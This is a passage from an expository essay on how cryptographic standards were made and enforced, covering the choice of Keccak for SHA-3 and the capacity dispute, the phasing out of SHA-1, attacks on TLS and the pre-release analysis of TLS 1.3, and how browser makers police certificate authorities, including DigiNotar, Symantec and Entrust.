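The rows are hard to compare. An attack on the compression function alone gives the attacker more freedom than a real forger would have, and the attacks on Grøstl, JH and Skein needed too much computation for anyone to confirm them by running them. Keccak had also received somewhat less scrutiny than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein, so its large margin may partly have reflected less effort by attackers. Chang and colleagues acknowledged this but still considered the margin a good sign. They thought Grøstl and JH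 would probably need more rounds.

On 2 October 2012 NIST chose Keccak for SHA-3. It was designed by Guido Bertoni, Michaël Peeters, Gilles Van Assche and Joan Daemen, who had also co-designed Rijndael. Chang and colleagues wrote that any of the five finalists would have been acceptable and that none offered a compelling improvement over SHA-2. Keccak and BLAKE both had very large security margins. BLAKE was faster in software, but its operations resembled SHA-2's, so a future attack on SHA-2 seemed more likely to work on BLAKE than on Keccak. Keccak was faster in hardware and had nothing in common with SHA-2. NIST called it "an essential insurance policy" in case anyone broke SHA-2.

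### How the sponge works

Keccak's designers called their construction a sponge. It keeps a state of 1,600 bits, divided into two parts called the rate and the capacity. To absorb a message, the function combines one block of it with the rate, flipping each bit where the block has a 1. It then scrambles all 1,600 bits with a fixed, reversible function called a permutation, and repeats both steps for each remaining block. To squeeze out a hash, it reads bits from the rate, scrambling the state again if it needs more. It never combines the message directly with the capacity or outputs bits from it.

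This hidden part prevents an attack that the older design allows. A SHA-256 hash is the function's entire final state, so anyone who sees the hash can continue the computation from there. If a program authenticates messages by hashing a secret key followed by the message, an attacker who sees one result can add text to the message and compute the correct hash for the longer version without knowing the key. Standard message authentication codes avoid the problem by hashing twice, and NIST required every SHA-3 entry to resist the attack without that extra step.

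The capacity also sets the security level. *Keccak and the SHA-3 Standardization*, the designers' slides for NIST, gives a bound for an attacker who treats the permutation as a black box. After N calls to the permutation, the attacker's chance of telling a sponge with a capacity of c bits from an ideal hash function is at most about N²/2^(c+1). That chance stays small until N approaches 2^(c/2), the birthday bound again. The proof assumes that the permutation behaves like a random one, so cryptanalysts could concentrate on the permutation.

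A larger capacity gives more security but leaves a smaller rate, so the function absorbs less of the message before each scrambling and runs more slowly.

### The dispute over capacity

NIST's rules for the competition required a 256-bit hash to withstand a collision search of about 2^128 steps and a search of about 2^256 steps for an input with a given hash. A sponge needs a capacity of 512 bits to meet the second requirement. The 512-bit hash needs a capacity of 1,024 bits, which leaves a rate of only 576 bits.

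Early in 2013 NIST proposed halving these capacities, to 256 and 512 bits. Every kind of attack on the 256-bit version would then take about 2^128 steps. According to the Keccak Team (2013), the proposal came out of discussions with NIST that February, and John Kelsey of NIST presented it publicly soon afterwards. The team called the 128-bit level "rock-solid" in its *News archives 2013* and argued that designers should match the security levels of a system's parts, because a system is only as strong as its weakest point.

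The proposal attracted little protest until September, when newspapers published leaked documents on the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards. After that, a US agency's proposal to reduce security looked sinister. Even so, one of the designers of BLAKE2, a successor to BLAKE, told NIST in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3* that there was probably no secret agenda. Daemen had said in January that the team had considered a faster Keccak to compete with BLAKE2.

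Other critics objected to NIST changing the rules. Bernstein (2017) complained that NIST had demanded 2^256 throughout the competition and then "suddenly proposed dropping to 2^128" for a program 1.2 times as fast. In *SHA-3 FIPS-202*, a mailing-list exchange involving Pintér (2015), another member recalled that NIST had eliminated the entrant CubeHash for resisting such searches too weakly. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (2013) pointed out that NIST had adopted the AES winner unmodified.

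The Keccak team had the better technical case. Nobody can carry out 2^128 steps, so the extra strength has no practical use, and it slows the function. The function absorbs 1,088 bits per scrambling at a capacity of 512 bits, compared with 1,344 at a capacity of 256, which explains Bernstein's factor of 1.2. For the 512-bit hash, the proposal would have raised the rate from 576 bits to 1,088, nearly doubling the speed. But the objection to the procedure was also sound. People who had not studied Keccak trusted it because cryptographers had attacked a known design under known rules, and a late change by the organiser weakened that assurance even if the change was harmless.

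NIST gave way, and FIPS 202, the standard it published in August 2015, keeps the original capacities for the four fixed-length hashes. The lower capacity of 256 bits remains in SHAKE128, whose output can be any length. NIST said that users of SHA-2 did not need to move to SHA-3. SHA-3 functions are used elsewhere, including in NIST's post-quantum standards.

### Retiring SHA-1

NIST reacted quickly to Wang's attack on SHA-1. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010 (NIST, 2022). But it did not prohibit new SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013.

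Other users were slower to abandon SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin attribute this to the long wait for an actual collision, the difficulty of using simple collisions to attack a protocol, and the cost of migration. When they wrote, browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, but many email programs still accepted them, and Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, still relied on SHA-1. Leaving SHA-1 switched on was risky even where few people chose it, because an attacker in the middle of a connection could sometimes make both sides use it.

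Replacing SHA-1 was less urgent in some of its remaining uses. An attacker who does not know the secret key behind a message authentication code cannot prepare a collision in advance, so NIST continued to allow SHA-1 in these codes, and also for deriving keys and generating random numbers.

In December 2022 NIST announced that it would also end, by 31 December 2030, the uses of SHA-1 that do not depend on collision resistance. It plans to remove the algorithm from its hash standard, and after that date the federal government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. NIST updated the announcement in April 2026 and kept the deadline, which falls 25 years after Wang's group published their attack. According to NIST's transition plan, the specification will remain available after 2030 for people who need to handle data that SHA-1 protected before then.

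## TLS: from repairing a protocol to analysing it before release

Attackers have often broken TLS connections by exploiting the way TLS combined its primitives, or the outdated options it still allowed, without breaking the ciphers or hash functions themselves. For almost twenty years, engineers repaired such weaknesses after someone published an attack, but for TLS 1.3 they asked researchers to look for them before the release.

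### From Netscape's SSL to TLS 1.2

Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, released version 2.0 of its Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) in 1995 and version 3.0 in 1996. As online shopping grew, the IETF turned SSL into a standard and renamed it TLS. It published version 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008.

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and propose changes to a shared draft, and the group publishes the text once it reaches "rough consensus", meaning that it has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, contrast this with the SHA-3 competition, in which each team submitted a complete design. Each version of TLS also built on the last so that old and new software could still connect.

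This made weaknesses hard to remove. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the way browsers sent secrets to servers. The browser put a random secret into a fixed format and encrypted it with the server's RSA public key. If the decrypted message had the wrong format, the server returned a distinctive error. An attacker who had recorded an encrypted secret could send the server many altered copies, and each response narrowed the range of possible values until only the secret was left. Under TLS 1.0, servers were supposed to hide the error by carrying on with a random secret. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old format for compatibility even though a safer one had become available, and researchers continued to find servers that leaked the same information in other ways.

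A second weakness came from the order in which TLS applied two sound operations. It computed an authentication code for each piece of data, padded the data and code to a whole number of cipher blocks, and then encrypted them. Serge Vaudenay showed that a server's reaction to altered data could reveal whether the padding was correct, which an attacker could use to recover the data. Van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, recounts that TLS 1.1 required servers to take about the same time whether or not the padding was correct. Its designers knew that a small timing difference remained but thought nobody could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson exploited it in an attack called Lucky 13. The full repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

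Hasty repairs could also weaken security. After the BEAST attack of 2011 on block ciphers in TLS 1.0, many sites switched to RC4, an older cipher whose output had known statistical biases. An attack on RC4 in 2013 needed about 2^34 encryptions of the same secret. Van der Merwe and two colleagues cut that number to between 2^26 and 2^28 when the secret was a password. The IETF banned RC4 from TLS in early 2015, when more than 30 per cent of connections still used it.

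### Old versions and weak options

In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network makes two computers use a weaker protocol version or option than they otherwise would. Bhargavan's *Protecting TLS 1.3 from Legacy Vulnerabilities* lists five well-known examples, including POODLE, DROWN and Logjam.

POODLE, an attack published in 2014, exploited the way browsers retried failed connections. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a protocol version they did not support, so browsers tried again with an older one. By blocking the first attempts, an attacker could make the browser and server fall back to SSL 3.0, then recover data through a padding weakness like the one Vaudenay found.

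The DROWN attack of 2016 exploited SSL 2.0 even if the browser did not use it. If a server supported both SSL 2.0 and modern TLS with the same RSA key, an attacker could record a TLS connection and use the server's SSL 2.0 responses to carry out Bleichenbacher's attack on the recorded connection. According to van der Merwe, about 3.5 per cent of some 150,000 surveyed sites still supported SSL 2.0 in February 2018.

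Logjam, published in 2015, exploited weak options. In the 1990s US rules restricted exports of strong cryptography, so early versions of the protocol included deliberately weak "export-grade" choices. For Diffie–Hellman this meant a prime p of only 512 bits. The attack works as follows:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie–Hellman, and the attacker changes the offer to the export-grade kind.
2. A server that still supports this option chooses a 512-bit prime and signs it together with its key share.
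3. The attacker changes the server's reply so that it names ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The signature remains valid because it covers the prime and the key share but not the name of the option. The browser accepts the short prime.
4. The attacker computes the server's secret from its key share, derives the connection's keys, and forges the final authentication codes that should have exposed the tampering.

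Most of the work in the last step depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance and then break each connection quickly.

David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had described an early attack of this type in 1996, and the IETF dropped the export options in TLS 1.1. Van der Merwe therefore blames the people who left them switched on, not the standards process. That seems too generous to the process, because TLS 1.2 still had a signature that did not cover the chosen option, and van der Merwe also calls Logjam the result of a protocol flaw.

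### The TLS 1.3 handshake

The working group published its first draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014. It wanted to remove weak features and make connections start faster, partly because Google had developed a quicker protocol called QUIC. A new connection under TLS 1.2 needed two round trips between browser and server before the browser could send a request. TLS 1.3 needs one, because the browser sends its key shares in its first message, before the server has chosen a kind of Diffie–Hellman. The browser has to guess which kinds the server will accept, and if it guesses wrong, the server asks for another key share and the handshake starts again. Otherwise, the server sends in one batch its own key share, its certificate, a signature and an authentication code known as the Finished message. The browser checks them, sends its own Finished message and can immediately send its request.

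The server's signature stops attacks like Logjam. It covers the browser's first message as the server received it, so if an attacker has altered that message, the signature does not match the browser's own copy. A separate defence guards against attackers forcing both sides back to TLS 1.2. A server that supports 1.3 but receives a request for 1.2 puts a fixed marker in its random number, and a browser that supports 1.3 ends the connection if it sees the marker. In TLS 1.2's Diffie–Hellman modes, the server signs the random number, so an attacker cannot remove the marker.

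The working group also removed features that had caused trouble:

| Removed from TLS 1.3 | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Sending a secret under the server's RSA key | Bleichenbacher's attack; a stolen key exposes old recordings |
| Diffie–Hellman primes of the server's own choosing | Servers could choose weak ones |
| Authenticating, padding and then encrypting | Vaudenay's attack and Lucky 13 |
| RC4 | Biased output |
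| Compression | The CRIME attack of 2012, which inferred secrets from the length of compressed data |
| Renegotiation, a new handshake inside an open connection | An attacker could add data to the start of a victim's session |
| MD5 signatures | The SLOTH attack of 2016, which used collisions to impersonate users |

Financial firms objected to the first removal, but the working group still dropped RSA encryption. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* describes how companies in some industries rely on tools that passively monitor encrypted traffic on their own networks. With RSA encryption, a monitor that holds the server's private key can read all of this traffic.

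One new feature, called 0-RTT, trades security for speed. A browser that has visited a server before can use a shared key from that connection to encrypt a request in the first message of a new one. An attacker can record this message and send it again, so an online shop that doesn't check for repeats might process an order twice. Rescorla forbids applications to use 0-RTT unless someone has specified which of their messages are safe to repeat.

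### Analysing the drafts

Cryptographers had published proofs about the TLS handshake before 2014, but none of these proofs fully covered how different handshakes interact. That year, the Triple Handshake attack combined several handshakes to impersonate a user. It revived a 2009 attack on renegotiation, for which the IETF had already issued a mandatory fix.

Tamarin and ProVerif are programs suited to this problem. A researcher specifies what honest parties and the attacker can do, and what properties the protocol should have. The attacker may read, block, alter or invent any message. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains that Tamarin produces either a proof that the properties hold for any number of participants, or a counterexample, which is an attack. These "symbolic" tools treat cryptography as ideal, so nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. This simplification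 lets them search combinations of connections that people would struggle to check by hand.

Other groups wrote "computational" proofs, which use games and reductions. One such proof, for draft 5, showed that the keys from the handshake were safe to use for encrypting data. The working group had made this easier to prove by using separate keys for the handshake and the data. Draft 7 took much of its core from OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed and analysed for this purpose.

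In 2015 a team from Oxford and Royal Holloway modelled draft 10 in Tamarin. The draft met its goals, but the working group planned to let servers ask users to identify themselves with a certificate after the handshake. When the team added this feature to its model, Tamarin found an attack. Scott (2015), in *Revision 10*, reported it to the mailing list on 31 October, and Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, set out the steps:

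1. Alice connects to Charlie, a malicious server, and Charlie connects to Bob, an honest one. Each pair keeps a shared key for reconnecting.
2. Alice reconnects to Charlie, who reconnects to Bob and passes Alice's and Bob's random numbers between them. The two connections have different keys but the same opening messages.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires identification. Bob requests a certificate and a signature, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice. She signs a hash of the opening messages, and Charlie gives her signature to Bob, who now takes Charlie for Alice.

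The signed hash left out the Finished messages, which depend on each connection's key. Draft 11 included them, so a signature Alice made for Charlie would no longer be valid for Bob. Someone had already proposed this change, but the working group had not realised that security depended on it. Another team had proved draft 10 secure at about the same time. Van der Merwe presumes that this team missed the problem because the new feature was not officially part of the draft.

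The tools needed a lot of human help. Tamarin could not find full proofs for TLS 1.3 by itself, so Cremers and colleagues inspected its partial proofs and supplied intermediate results to guide it.

Later work came closer to running software. In *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi analysed draft 18 with ProVerif and with CryptoVerif, a tool for computational proofs. They also built a working implementation from which they could extract ProVerif models. They described a way to replay a user's authenticated 0-RTT data, and the working group added warnings about it. Another team used F-star, a programming language that checks proofs about a program's behaviour, to write the part of TLS that encrypts data. Their code worked with Chrome and Firefox.

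The working group did not fix every problem researchers reported. In draft 18, Cremers and colleagues found that after late identification a user's software could not be sure whether the server had accepted its certificate, because servers may reject a certificate silently. They asked the group to guarantee that both sides would agree on this. Draft 21 still had the same behaviour, and the current standard only includes a warning that applications that need to know must arrange their own confirmation.

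The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after 28 drafts and more than four years. The text ran to 160 pages.

### What the proofs assume and leave out

Every proof about TLS covers a model of the protocol that leaves something out. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, published in 2017 by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, covered six of the eight properties claimed for draft 21, omitting downgrade protection and the hiding of the parties' identities. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi had examined downgrades in draft 18, but not authentication after the handshake.

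Computational proofs assume only that nobody can break certain primitives, while symbolic proofs assume ideal cryptography. For some systems, a theorem shows that a symbolic proof implies a computational one. *LURK-T* (2025) notes that no such theorem exists for TLS, so LURK-T's designers used both methods. New key exchange methods, such as the hybrid post-quantum ones now in use, need their own analysis.

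Proofs also depend on how people use the protocol. TLS 1.3 lets two parties start from a secret key agreed on elsewhere, and its designers assumed that exactly one client and one server would know it. But some organisations share a key among a group. In the 2019 paper *Selfie*, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that an outsider who doesn't know the key can then reroute connections so that a member talks to the wrong party.

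Rescorla leaves side channels largely to the people who implement the primitives. TLS 1.3 can pad messages to disguise their length, but it has no specific defence against an observer who studies the size and timing of encrypted data. Such an observer can often tell which film someone is streaming from a fixed catalogue. A proof about the protocol also does not cover programming errors such as Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory.

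Supporting older versions of TLS can make TLS 1.3 connections less secure. If a server also accepts RSA encryption under TLS 1.2, an attacker may be able to use Bleichenbacher's method to impersonate the server in TLS 1.3 connections. Rescorla proposes disabling RSA encryption in every version.

### Whether analysis before release works better

Paterson and van der Merwe call the older process "design, release, break, patch" and the newer one "design, break, fix, release". Under the older process, researchers built their reputations by publishing attacks on a protocol already in use, and users remained exposed until a repair reached them. With TLS 1.3, researchers could publish equally prominent papers about drafts of the protocol. Paterson and van der Merwe do not put all the blame on the earlier designers, because the analysis tools were not ready when TLS 1.2 came out in 2008.

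The two attacks on user identification support their argument. Fixing the flaw in draft 10 meant editing the draft, whereas the renegotiation flaw of 2009 required an extension to every version in use. Five years later, the Triple Handshake attack got around that extension. *It Takes a Village* (2025) counts the formal analysis of TLS among the success stories of its field.

It is harder to say how much of TLS 1.3's strength comes from analysing it before release. The working group also removed most of the features that attackers had used, which alone would have made the protocol safer. Paterson and van der Merwe had doubts about the process too. The drafts changed so fast that analyses soon went out of date, and at a workshop in February 2016, almost two years into the work, there was still no full list of the properties TLS 1.3 should have. They suggested that it might have been better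 to settle the requirements first, then design the protocol and prove it secure before release, and that a NIST-style competition might suit TLS.

### Getting past old network equipment

TLS 1.3 then ran into a problem that no proof had covered. Many companies and network operators use "middleboxes", such as firewalls, that inspect passing traffic. Field measurements showed that a significant number of them handled connections incorrectly when a browser and server agreed to use TLS 1.3, even though only the browser and server needed to support the new version.

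The working group responded by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. The browser puts the number for version 1.2 in the old version field and uses an extension to list the versions it supports. In a compatibility mode, it also sends a session number that TLS 1.3 doesn't need, and both sides send a dummy message left over from the older protocol. To a middlebox, the exchange looks like two computers resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session.

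The disguise helped TLS 1.3 spread. In the third quarter of 2026, TLS 1.3 and QUIC, which uses the TLS 1.3 handshake, carried 93.89 per cent of web traffic, up from 92.53 per cent a year earlier. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) takes these figures from Cloudflare Radar, and they include automated traffic. Cloudflare handles encrypted connections for many websites and can upgrade them all at once, so servers elsewhere may be further behind.

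In July 2026 the IETF published a revised TLS 1.3 specification. Software that follows it must not negotiate TLS 1.0 or 1.1, but may still negotiate TLS 1.2.

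## Web certificates: trust in organisations that must be watched

TLS lets a browser check that a server holds the private key matching its certificate, but not that the certificate authority (CA) issued the certificate to the right party. That depends on how carefully the CA's staff check applicants and protect the CA's computers, so it is not enough for outside experts to vet a CA once, as they vetted AES.

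### From root to website

Every browser relies on a root store, a list of root certificates that comes with the browser or the operating system. Each root certificate contains the public key of a CA that the software's maker trusts. Because root keys are hard to replace, CAs rarely use them directly. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, whose key signs the certificates of websites. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that CAs run many intermediates to limit the damage if something goes wrong with one.

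A server sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser then checks the chain:

1. The name in the website's certificate matches the address, and the certificate has not expired.
2. The intermediate's key produced the signature on the website's certificate.
3. A root key in the store produced the signature on the intermediate's certificate.

Before issuing a certificate, the CA must check that the applicant controls the name. It might ask the applicant to put a random value on the website or in the name's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns web names into network addresses.

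The browser accepts any certificate chain that ends at a root in its store, without checking whether the website's owner chose that CA. Every trusted CA can therefore issue certificates that browsers will accept for any site. Chrome's root programme includes 43 CA owners, and a failure at one of them can expose the customers of all the others. The forged MD5 certificate of 2008 threatened every website for the same reason. A website's owner can publish a DNS record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for the site. CAs have to obey the record, but browsers do not check it, so it offers no protection against a CA that intruders control.

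### Rules, audits and removal

The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements set rules for how CAs check applicants, how long certificates may last and when CAs must revoke them. The deadline for revocation is 24 hours in the most serious cases and five days for other faulty certificates. According to the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), changing these rules requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers.

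Outside auditors check certificate authorities every year against either the WebTrust criteria, written by accountants' professional bodies, or standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

Browser and operating-system makers, not the forum, decide which CAs their products trust, using rules called root programmes. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. CAs that break the rules must publish incident reports, which anyone can question. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 72 incidents open with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, on 1 October 2024. The largest group, 22, concerned certificates that CAs had revoked too late.

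### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites and government services. It had passed its audits and was accredited to issue certificates with the legal force of a handwritten signature. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the investigation into the break-in that destroyed it.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and moved on to its office computers. On 1 July the intruder reached the protected network that held the eight servers running its CAs. These servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed commands through other machines. The signing keys were in a separate security device, and staff had to activate them with a smartcard. But some servers signed lists of revoked certificates automatically, which required an active key. An intruder who controlled such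 a server could use the key without stealing it. The first forged certificate dates from 10 July.

DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the forged certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. It had missed a certificate valid for Google's sites, which somebody posted publicly on 28 August. By then, attackers had been using it for weeks to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by planting false entries in DNS servers.

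Many browsers that received the forged certificate queried DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. Those queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers did not send such queries. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds that attackers could have blocked or faked the queries.

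Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 forged certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder controlled the servers where DigiNotar kept its logs and had tampered with the logs. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's records. Because nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from forged ones, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting any of them. The company went bankrupt in September.

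### Certificate Transparency

Google had no way to find out which certificates DigiNotar had signed in its name. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the break-in as the motive for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a nearly final version to several logs, which independent organisations run.
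2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate soon.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.
4. The operators add the certificate to their logs, which are append-only, meaning that nobody may change or remove an entry.
5. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates in their names.

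The blog Educated Guesswork explains why the log first returns a promise. If the operator published a new version of the log once a day, and the CA had to wait until the certificate was in it, customers would wait hours for each certificate.

The log is a Merkle tree, which lets anyone check a long list using a few hashes. Suppose it holds four certificates. The operator hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4, then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. Hashing H12 and H34 together gives the root hash, which the operator signs. Changing any certificate would change the root hash.

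A proof of inclusion shows that a certificate is in the log. In an example from *Certificate Transparency* (2026), the operator proves that the log contains the third certificate by supplying only two hashes, H4 and H12. The checker hashes the certificate to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the signed root hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes.

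A proof of consistency shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. If the log grows from four certificates to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and H5678, a single hash that covers the four new entries. The operator supplies H5678, and anyone who kept the old root can hash the two together and compare the result with the new root. An operator who had altered an old entry could pass this check only by finding a collision in the hash function.

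These proofs don't show whether a certificate is legitimate. A monitor can report that a certificate exists, but usually only the website's owner knows whether anyone ordered it. A forged certificate works until somebody notices it and the CA or the browser makers block it. Monitors cannot see certificates that a CA never logged, and software that does not require timestamps still accepts them. A dishonest log operator could also show one tree to browsers and another to monitors. Each tree would pass its own checks, so people would discover the fraud only by comparing the signed roots they had received.

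Even a properly run log helps only if somebody notices the bad certificates in it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina said they were internal tests. All twelve appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare missed them even though it runs both a log and a monitor. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and its staff could not keep up with the number of certificates issued for its other names. Outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them, but said their detection was lucky because most DNS software would have accepted them even if they had not been logged.

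### The removal of Symantec

The logs supplied some of the first evidence against Symantec, a security company whose CA brands included VeriSign and RapidSSL. In 2015 Google told Symantec that it had found an unauthorised certificate for google.com. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more by searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

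In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public mailing list reported more suspicious certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates in its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed cases. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides.

Symantec had four such partners, which together had issued more than 30,000 certificates. Google said in its announcement, quoted in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, that the initial set of 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000. Investigators had shown that Symantec could not vouch for the checks behind the larger set, but not that most of those certificates were wrong.

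Symantec replied that it had supervised its partners through their WebTrust audits. Mozilla found serious gaps in those audits. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, so the audit did not cover all the Symantec roots under which CrossCert could issue certificates. Certisur, in Argentina, had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certsuperior, in Mexico, had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, and a later audit found untrained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec's auditors had reported in 2015 that unauthorised employees could issue certificates, and Mozilla acknowledged that it had not objected at the time.

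Browser makers agreed to remove Symantec in stages because an immediate ban would have broken many websites. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for Chrome to reject the oldest certificates from April 2018 and everything from Symantec's old systems that October. Full removal came three years after Google first used the logs to show that Symantec did not know which certificates it had issued.

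### The removal of Entrust

The case against Entrust, a CA for more than twenty years, rested mainly on how it handled small mistakes. In March 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. These were "extended validation" certificates, for which a CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* recounts that Entrust at first refused to revoke them and continued to issue more with the same fault. Entrust argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link had no effect on security and that revocation would harm its customers, and it proposed changing the rule.

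Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates after protests on Mozilla's public forum. By 1 May it had revoked about 55 per cent of them, although the deadline for revoking them was five days. Mozilla's list includes similar delays going back to 2020, after which Entrust had promised to do better.

Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla reached the same decision a month later. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) explained that Entrust's latest plan was not meaningfully different from the promises it had made in 2020 and then broken. In Entrust's own account, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) acknowledged that the company had misread the rules and given customers extensions that the rules did not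 allow.

Entrust was probably right that the missing link put nobody at risk. The delay was more worrying than the fault, because a CA needs to replace certificates just as quickly after a key is stolen. Entrust had repeatedly failed to replace them quickly even when it had time to prepare and no attacker to deal with.

Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates issued before 12 November 2024, and Firefox those issued up to the end of that month. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* describes this method as a way to wind down a CA that is not immediately dangerous. Because a CA can backdate its own certificates, Chrome used the logs' timestamps to tell old ones from new. Sectigo, a competitor, took over Entrust's public certificate business in early 2025.

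### Shorter lifetimes

Even when a CA revokes a certificate promptly, browsers often don't detect the revocation. To check, a browser may have to contact the CA's server while the page loads. This slows the page, can reveal to the CA which site the user is visiting, and fails if the server doesn't answer. Expiry dates are more dependable because the browser can check them without contacting a server.

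In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of web certificates in three steps.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

CAs will also have to check control of a domain more often. They could previously reuse a check for 398 days, but by 2029 the limit will be 10 days.

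The ballot argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day the CA issued it and becomes less reliable afterwards. For example, someone who sells a domain might keep a working certificate for the new owner's site. If such a change is equally likely on any day of a certificate's life, the certificate remains valid for an average of 199 days after the change under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. Shorter lifetimes also help CAs to change algorithms. Chrome plans to reject one common type of CA key from March 2027, and Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before then.

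The new limit would have done little to stop the DigiNotar attack. Only 49 days passed between the first forged certificate and the public disclosure, and an intruder with access to the signing keys can issue new certificates as old ones expire.

Website operators will have to renew about eight times a year instead of once, which is impractical without automation. The ballot treats wider automation as a side benefit. Entrust had blamed some of its late revocations on customers who froze system changes at the end of a quarter or over the holidays, and automated replacement would leave less reason for such delays.

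### Who holds the power

Twenty-five CAs voted for the 47-day limit, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five CAs abstained and none voted against. The CAs may have had less choice than the vote suggests. *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that CAs refused to accept shorter lifetimes before 2020, so Apple imposed the 398-day limit alone. CAs had to comply because few customers would buy a certificate that did not work on Apple's devices. Individual browser makers still set stricter rules than the forum. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells the university's website managers that from 31 December 2026 their certificates will last only 90 days, because of Chrome's policies on intermediate CAs.

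Critics can fairly object that four American organisations decide which CAs the world's websites may use. Removal can end a CA's business, but no regulator has to approve it and no independent body hears appeals. Google's test of value against risk is broad enough to justify almost any decision. Google also runs its own CA, so it sets rules for its competitors.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that nobody else has enforced the rules. DigiNotar had passed its audits. Symantec's auditors reported problems, but the company remained trusted until browser makers acted. The forum has no power to remove anyone. Official recognition did not protect users in the Fina case either. Fina was on an EU list of trusted providers and in Microsoft's root store, but Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include it in theirs.

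The reply is convincing about the past. Browser makers also published much of their evidence against Symantec and Entrust, and Symantec confirmed that Mozilla's list was accurate. But both companies had long, documented records of failure, so their removals are a poor test of how browser makers would treat a CA with a stronger defence. That CA would have to persuade the same companies that decided to remove it, or go to court while its customers left.

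## Testing implementations: what a FIPS 140 certificate covers

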